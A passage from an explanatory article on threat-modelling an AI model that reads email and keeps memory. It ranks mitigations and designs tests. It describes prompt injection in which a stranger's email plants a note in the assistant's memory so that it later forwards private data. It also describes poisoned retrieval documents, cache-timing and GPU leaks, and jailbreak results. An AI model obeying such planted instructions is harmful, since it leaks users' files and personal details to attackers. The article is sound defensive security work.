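No reply has been reported, so users can't be sure when to expect a fix. In a related case, Tokarev and Itach couldn't complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, so they published their own patches for the five remaining flaws.

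Ibrahim and colleagues recommend that the server check who owns a conversation before restoring it. This would fix the direct leak but not the timing leak, which requires separate caches or another way to hide whether a prompt was cached. To fix the memory problem, developers would have to track and clear every copy of a prompt during processing. The log is easier to deal with because LM Studio already has a setting that stopped the recovery in their test.

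### What changes when the model runs locally

The table compares a hosted assistant with a version that keeps everything on one user's machine.

| Layer | Attackers who lose access | Attackers who remain | New attackers, or attackers with more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Insiders at the provider | Outside authors; local processes | Malicious model providers |
| Conversation history | Insiders; holders of a stolen online account | Local processes that can see the chat | Anyone who can read the device's disk or a backup |
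| Saved memory | Insiders; holders of a stolen online account | Outside authors who can get a note saved | Local processes that can edit the stored notes |
| Retrieval index | Insiders; other customers, if isolation fails | Outside authors of documents the user adds | Local processes that can read the extracted text |
| Cache | Other customers | None through a shared server cache | Other clients, if the user shares the server |
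| Log | Insiders; customer administrators | None through the provider's logs | Local processes; repair technicians with access to the disk |

A malicious model file can also harm a hosted service, but the service's staff choose and test the model. A local user may have to decide alone whether to trust a file from an unknown uploader, and is also responsible for updating the software and configuring its server.

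A network observer can learn nothing about a conversation that never leaves the machine. If the user opens the local model server to other devices, the observer can see that traffic, and can read the text if the connection isn't encrypted. A website may also be able to reach the server through the user's browser. Duma's *Private by Design or Exposed by Default* examines one such technique, DNS rebinding, which makes the browser treat a private address as part of the attacker's site.

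Running an assistant locally doesn't remove the risk from text written by outsiders. If the fictional assistant ran on the user's laptop but read and sent email, a stranger could still try to plant an instruction in its memory. The attack in Trojan Hippo Bench depends on the assistant's memory and tools, regardless of who owns the computer.

### What a process under the same account gains

Ibrahim and colleagues include an attacker that runs as a process under the user's account, because browser extensions, code-editor plug-ins and other utilities run alongside local models on ordinary desktops. This attacker is realistic, but it can often read most of the user's files already, so it may still gain little from leftover prompts.

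Leftover prompts let an attacker read conversations from before the attack. Malware that arrives on Friday might record new conversations, but it can read Monday's only if the computer has kept them. The prompts may also contain thoughts the user never wrote down anywhere else, and Murtuza suggests that they can reveal more than a private diary. Text copied into the prompts may include documents the user deleted before the malware arrived.

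Programs running under one account also don't always have the same access. Chung and Badhe define local malware by its stated permissions and assume it can't open protected stores. A program that can read a chat application's log but not the user's documents can get information from the log that it would not otherwise have.

Some programs may not need to read the files. *I Know What You Said* describes an attack in which an unprivileged program infers a local model's input and output from patterns in the processor's cache. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that one process could recover data another had left in the memory of certain graphics processors, even between containers, which are meant to keep programs apart. Ibrahim and colleagues assume that the hardware works correctly, so these attacks add to the risks they measured.

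The objection is still strong when a process can read all the user's files, because clearing prompts from memory would achieve little if the same conversations were in a readable history on disk. The objection does not apply to the isolation findings, because the client who restored another person's conversation had no access to the computer's files.

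## From assumptions to a ranked list of mitigations

A threat model for the fictional assistant should state its assumptions so that someone can find out whether they are false.

### Assumptions that someone can check

The assistant runs on its makers' servers. The description of its four features leaves several points unspecified, so the table states an assumption for each one and a way to check it.

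| Assumption | Kind | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who knows the user's address can put text in the mailbox | Capability | Write from a new outside account and ask the assistant to read the message |
| An attacker can practise on the same product | Capability | Open an account under a new name and connect a mailbox |
| A link cannot fill in the text box | Capability | Open a test link that contains a harmless question |
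| The assistant can save a note after reading email, without a request | Storage | Have it read a test email that mentions a preference, then look at the notes |
| Every note enters all of its owner's later sessions and nobody else's | Storage | Save an invented fact, then inspect the context window in new sessions from two accounts |
| Data leaves only when the assistant sends, replies to or forwards email | Environment | Ask it to show an image from a server the makers own, then read that server's log |
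| Code outside the model checks ownership on every request for stored text | Environment | Run the tests with two accounts on every route |
| Outsiders cannot alter the model that the makers buy from a provider | Environment | Read the provider's documentation and record the date |

If a check fails, the makers have to revise the threat model before they rank mitigations. For example, if a link can fill in the text box, promotional links become another way to write to memory.

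The last check is weak because the makers cannot inspect the provider's servers. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, propose that the product team state what an attacker might have done to a bought-in component before it arrived, and justify any limits on that. The team then treats the result like a weakness found in its own product. The justification can be a record of the component's origin, its producer's reputation, or properties such as wide use and study by outside researchers.

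These justifications differ in strength. A signed record can show that nobody has changed a file since its producer signed it, but popularity is weak evidence against a fault that nobody has looked for. The makers of the fictional assistant might reasonably assume that outsiders cannot alter the provider's model, but they cannot assume that outsiders have no influence on its output, because the model reads email that outsiders send. Ordinary code should therefore control whether a message is sent, and the makers should review their assumption about the model whenever they change models.

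### From access to threats

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues contrast two ways of finding threats. In a top-down analysis, the team starts with a known attack and works out how someone could carry it out on this product. The MITRE ATLAS catalogue supports this approach, but the team has to review the whole design again for each new attack.

A bottom-up analysis starts with the product's weaknesses. For each one, the team records which asset an attacker could affect and how. The method defines nine attacker abilities: four degrees of reading an asset, four of writing to it, and withholding it from others. A separate list gives the minimum abilities each known attack needs. An attack is in scope if the product's weaknesses together supply those abilities. When researchers publish a new attack, the team can compare its requirements with the existing record.

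The approach still works only for attacks that someone has described, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining it with top-down analysis. They apply it to a company's document-search system and conclude that the filter around the model is the likely weak point. They reached this conclusion by analyzing the design, so a team would still need to attack the filter to learn how weak it is.

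One of their writing abilities, "contribute", means adding text without being able to read the rest, which describes an outside author well. The table below marks this ability as "add" and applies the method to the fictional assistant. Each entry describes access to another person's data. The local process is a malicious browser extension, and the insider has broad permissions.

| Where text persists | Outside author | Ordinary user | Holder of a stolen account | Local process | Network observer | Operator insider |
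|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Add | None | Write; read in part | Write; read in part | Observe traffic | Read and write |
| Conversation history | Add, through summaries of email | None | Read and write | Read and write | Observe traffic | Read and write |
| Saved memory | Add, through notes | None | Read and write | Read and write | None | Read and write |
| Retrieval index | Add, if the user uploads the file | None | Read and write | Read and write | Observe uploads | Read and write |
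| Cache | None | Observe, if users share a prompt cache | Observe | Read some copies on the device | Observe response times | Read |
| Log | Add | None | Add | Add | None | Read |
| Connected mailbox | Add | Add, like any sender | Read and send | Read and send | None | Read and send |

The outside author can add text almost everywhere but cannot read anything. This attacker can steal data only if the assistant sends it, so the makers may be able to prevent theft even when they cannot prevent the injection. The mailbox has its own row because deleting a poisoned note leaves the original email in place.

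Six threats follow from the table.

| Threat | Preconditions | Path | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate theft | The assistant reads outsiders' mail and can send to new addresses | A stranger's email makes it send a file in the same session | Loss of private files | Successful hijacks of all 13 models in the public competition |
| Planted instruction | The same, and it saves notes from mail | A note makes it forward a message in a later session | Loss of health or financial details | High success rates without defences in simulations by Das and colleagues |
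| Poisoned document | The user uploads an outsider's file, and the assistant can send to new addresses | A search brings the file's instruction into the context window | Loss of files or messages | Leong's tests with planted documents, which worked on some models |
| False fact | The assistant reads outsiders' mail and saves notes from it | A note records the wrong bank account, and the assistant later repeats it | Payment to the wrong person | Laboratory tests by Torres and colleagues |
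| Stolen account | A password is enough to sign in | The attacker reads old chats and sends mail as the user | Loss of privacy; impersonation | Cisco Talos's figures on attackers' use of valid accounts |
| Leak between users | One route to stored text lacks an ownership check | A request returns another person's text | Disclosure to strangers | ChatGPT's fault of March 2023 |

The last two threats have caused harm in real systems. The evidence for the first four comes mostly from experiments, which measure how often an attack succeeds but not how often anyone will attempt it.

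### Removing a precondition

A list of preconditions lets the makers look for changes that block several threats together.

| Precondition to remove | Threats blocked | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outsiders' mail | Immediate theft, planted instruction, false fact | Most of the mailbox feature |
| Sending to new addresses without the user's approval | Immediate theft, planted instruction, poisoned document | One confirmation for each new recipient |
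| Saving notes from outsiders' text | Planted instruction, false fact | Useful facts from email that the assistant forgets |
| Signing in with only a password | Stolen account, in many cases | An extra step at sign-in |
| Reaching stored text without an ownership check | Leak between users | Little or none |

Requiring approval for new recipients blocks half the threats and has only modest drawbacks. The simulated assistant in Trojan Hippo Bench has separate tools for sending, replying and forwarding, so a rule that covered only sending would leave the other two open. Das and colleagues also let the attacker imitate a colleague's display name or use a free email address, so the code has to compare full addresses. It must not treat someone as an existing contact just because they have written to the user, or an attacker could become an approved recipient by sending the malicious email.

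The rule doesn't stop an attacker who is already a contact, and an injected instruction could still make the assistant leave an urgent message out of a summary. It also doesn't help much against a stolen account, because the thief can approve recipients as the user. Chu makes a similar point with a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. The makers therefore need a separate control for sign-in, however well they restrict outgoing mail.

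### Ranking threats with uncertain numbers

Many teams rank threats by multiplying likelihood by impact. All the likelihoods and impacts in this table are invented.

| Threat | Likelihood in the first year | Impact out of 10 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate theft | 10% | 8 | 0.80 |
| False fact | 15% | 5 | 0.75 |
| Stolen account | 8% | 9 | 0.72 |
| Planted instruction | 5% | 9 | 0.45 |
| Poisoned document | 3% | 8 | 0.24 |
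| Leak between users | 1% | 10 | 0.10 |

Raising the estimate for a stolen account from 8% to 9% makes its product 0.81 and moves it from third place to first. Nobody could defend a one-point difference between guesses, so the order of the top three means very little.

Parts of the control ranking are more stable. Requiring approval for new recipients covers threats with a combined score of 1.49, compared with 1.20 for blocking memory notes drawn from outsiders' text and 0.72 for a second factor at sign-in. The likelihood of a stolen account would have to roughly double, to about 17%, before the second factor overtook the approval rule. The approval rule's lead over the memory rule is less stable and would disappear if the likelihood of a false fact rose from 15% to 21%. These totals hold only if each control works perfectly, which testing may disprove.

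More elaborate scoring still involves guesswork. *Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) uses DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 0 to 10 and averages the ratings. A threat rated 10 for damage and 4 for everything else averages 5.2, the same as a nuisance rated 2 for damage and 6 for everything else, although most teams would want to deal with the more damaging threat sooner.

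*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) would rate the deployment as a whole, including its data, tools, delegated authority and human oversight. Its formula is:

*R* = *f*(*E*, *F*, *I*, *D*, *O*)

Here *R* is the risk, *E* is exposure, *F* is how feasible the attack is, *I* is impact, *D* is the maturity of the defences and *O* is how easily staff can observe an attack. The function *f* has no fixed form, so two teams could agree on every input and still rank the threats differently. The inputs are more useful as a checklist than as a way to calculate a score.

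Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, avoid guessing likelihoods. They draw each attack as a tree of preconditions, execution and impact, attach defences to the steps they obstruct, and score how easy each step is with part of the CVSS method:

*E* = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

In this formula, *E* is exploitability. The four factors describe how close the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, which privileges it requires and whether a user must act. The easiest step sets the score when an attacker can choose between steps, and the hardest sets it when all of them are necessary. Impact is counted only once, at the end of the path.

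Their main example is a prompt injection that changes a healthcare assistant's advice. The easiest way to control the prompt is malware on the user's machine, which has an exploitability score of 3.89. The injection has the same exploitability, and adding its impact score of 3.60 gives 7.5 after rounding up. Endpoint protection lowers the malware's exploitability to 2.22, but the exploitability of the whole attack path falls only to 2.84 because a stolen login or a malicious user becomes the easiest way in. Adding the same impact score and rounding up gives a final score of 6.5.

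That result is a good argument for checking what an attacker would do next, but the method has weaknesses. Where no published vulnerability matches a step, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the score of a similar one, so the scoring still depends on judgement. They also rate the execution step as complex when at least half of the preconditions are complex. If the makers harden one of two ways in, the method can lower the score for the next step even though the attacker can still use the other way. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this treatment of ties conservative, although it makes the attack look harder.

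The scores also depend on the assumed access. Moia and colleagues gave the risk of wasted tokens a higher CVSS score when the attacker needed no privileges than when the attacker needed high privileges. A score copied from another threat model is of little use without its access assumptions.

### How different users change the choice

The makers still have to choose how to protect memory. Two of the defences from Trojan Hippo Bench act when the product saves text. With a retrieval index, these two protected Gemini 3.1 Pro equally well, and the information-flow policy did only slightly better. The choice therefore depends largely on which tasks users need.

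In the table, a "planner" mainly asks the assistant to remember earlier advice, and a "correspondent" mainly handles email. Both sets of weights are invented. The task scores are estimates based on the averages that Das and colleagues published and the tasks they say each defence broke.

| Task | Planner's weight | Correspondent's weight | Store only the user's messages | No writes after untrusted reading | Information-flow policy |
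|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall facts from the user | 25% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall facts from much earlier | 15% | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall its own suggestions | 35% | 5% | 25% | 95% | 95% |
| Recall something from a session in which it read mail | 5% | 15% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Reply with content in the user's request | 10% | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reply using facts saved while reading mail | 5% | 20% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
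| Reply combining an email with older facts | 5% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Planner's weighted score** | | | **74%** | **88%** | **83%** |
| **Correspondent's weighted score** | | | **96%** | **65%** | **55%** |

Each weighted score is the sum of the task scores multiplied by their weights:

*U* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight of task *i* and *s*ᵢ is its score. The planner would do best if the product stopped saving notes after reading mail, while the correspondent would do best if it stored only the user's messages. The policy's score for the last task is probably too high, because a complete version would block that reply as well. The policy's totals would then fall to 78% and 35%, but neither user's first choice would change.

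Das and colleagues found the same switch between their own recall-focused and email-heavy profiles. They had to choose the weights themselves because no public dataset shows what people ask assistants with memory and email to do. Instead of guessing, the makers can count how many tasks in their own product depend on memory of mail-reading sessions and how many depend on the assistant's own suggestions. By these scores, storing only the user's messages is better if the first count is more than 0.7 times the second.

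Answering mail is a main use of the fictional assistant, so the correspondent is the better attacker to base the ranking on. But storing only the user's messages doesn't work while the model writes the notes itself, so the makers would have to move note-writing to a separate program that receives only what the user types. The published scores come from a different memory design, so the makers would also need to measure how this change affects their own users' tasks.

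### The ranked list

| Rank | Mitigation | Main threats | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code requires approval for each new recipient and shows the user the full message | Immediate theft, planted instruction, poisoned document | Attackers who are already contacts; users who approve without reading |
| 2 | A separate program writes notes only from what the user types | Planted instruction, false fact | Outsiders' text that the user pastes; the original email in the mailbox |
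| 3 | A second factor at sign-in, and a notice when someone changes notes from a new device | Stolen account | Malicious browser extensions, which can act after sign-in |
| 4 | A second ownership check before stored text reaches the model | Leak between users | Records with the wrong owner |
| 5 | A model that better resists injected instructions | Immediate theft, planted instruction, poisoned document | New attacks |

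Lower implementation effort supports the first choice. On a four-level scale of effort, Nagaraja and Bahsi put a list of permitted tool calls at level 1 or 2 and strong sign-in checks at level 3, because the checks require work across several teams. An approval rule for recipients needs more design than a fixed list but is probably closer to the low end of the scale.

The more resistant model ranks last because it removes none of the attack's preconditions. The makers should still adopt it if it costs them little, since it leaves the user fewer bad messages to catch.

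### Turning threats into tests

The makers should run attacks only on their own deployment or on test accounts, with invented personal data and mailboxes they control. They should also check their assumption that the test network is isolated. Before the first attack, they should try to connect from inside the test copy to an outside server they own. If the connection succeeds, the network is not isolated and they should postpone the tests.

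The limits in this table are examples for a first round.

| Test | Attacker's access | Starting memory | Sessions | Attempt budget | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate theft | An outside mailbox and a practice account | Ten ordinary notes | One | 100 emails, with revisions after each result | An invented contract figure reaches the attacker's test mailbox |
| Planted instruction | The same | No notes in half the runs, ten in the others | One to read the email, ten harmless ones and one about tax | 40 rounds of practice, then 60 runs on new cases | Any personal detail reaches the attacker's test mailbox |
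| False fact | The same, and a supplier's name | The genuine bank details in half the runs, none in the others | One to read the email and one to ask for the details | 40 rounds of practice, then 60 runs on new cases | The assistant repeats the false details without naming the email as their source |

The number of sessions in a test has to match the threat. Chu's survey, whose literature search ended in April 2026, found no benchmark for attacks that cross sessions. Trojan Hippo Bench appeared the following month. It separates training cases from test cases, which is worth copying.

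Each case should start with a fresh memory store, as in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, so that a note from one attack cannot cause the next. The harmless sessions should also come in different orders, because a single order could make the attack look either fully reliable or much less so. When Das and colleagues shuffled these sessions for the sliding context window, the attack always worked in 14 of 20 trials and much less often in the other six.

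The testers should also record whether the planted instruction entered the notes and whether it reached the later context window. They need at least one run with the defences switched off, because otherwise a broken test could make the product look secure.

### Revising the ranking and recording what remains

Suppose the planted instruction enters the notes in 20 of 60 runs, but no personal detail reaches the attacker. The overall attack success rate is zero, but the memory rule has failed and the approval rule is the only protection left. The makers should repair the memory rule instead of moving it down the list. Even if no text had entered the notes in any of the 60 runs, the memory rule's true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence and assuming independent runs.

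A test can also replace an estimated likelihood with an observed result. If one test account can retrieve the other's notes, the likelihood of a leak between users goes from 1% to 100%. The leak's score then rises from 0.10 to 10, and the repair moves to the top of the list.

For each threat, the makers should record the risk that remains after the mitigation, the test and its date, who accepted the risk, and which change would reopen the decision. For example, they might record that a supplier in the user's contacts can still receive a stolen file, that the product manager accepted this risk until the next release, and that any new sending tool requires another test. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave alerts and logs out of their exploitability scores because these usually don't make a successful attack harder. But alerts and logs can shorten an attack and limit its damage, so they belong in the record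 of remaining risk.

### Configuration faults and a second layer

Critics can object that general threat models focus on elaborate attacks while ordinary configuration faults expose far more people. Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* cites a case that Malwarebytes reported in February 2026. A researcher said he had accessed a database belonging to Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes messages to several companies' models and has more than 50 million installations. The database reportedly held about 300 million messages from 25 million users. Its access rules let anyone read it without signing in, so an attacker would not have needed prompt injection.

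The case also shows why popularity is a poor reason to trust a third-party component. The fictional assistant's threat model includes the general condition that every request for stored text must pass an ownership check. But an engineer could not tell from that condition which database rule to inspect, or from a diagram whether the rule was correct.

The makers can add those facts in a second layer that lists, for each general assumption, the actual component, its current setting, a check and the person responsible. For example, "Code checks ownership on every request" might become a daily test in which a program without an account requests a record from the live database and must receive nothing. If the makers change databases, they need a new check in the second layer but can leave the general layer as it is.

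Karagjaur's (2025) master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems*, shows part of this process. He mapped a general model with seven system assets onto Mistral Small 3.1 and scored the completeness of the match at 0.93 out of 1, with six assets fully represented. He then ran a jailbreak test, which tries to make a model produce forbidden content. Turning on the official safety measure reduced harmful replies only from 78% to 70%.

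A completeness score shows that the general model describes the product's parts, but a product with an open database could score just as well. The jailbreak test was more informative about security because it showed that a particular setting helped only a little.

Adding a second layer resolves much of the objection, but only for components the team knows about. A forgotten test database would appear in neither layer, so the team also needs to search its hosting accounts and scan its public addresses for systems missing from the diagram. A small team with time for only one exercise before release should check its access rules, because an open database takes no skill to exploit and can expose every user at once.
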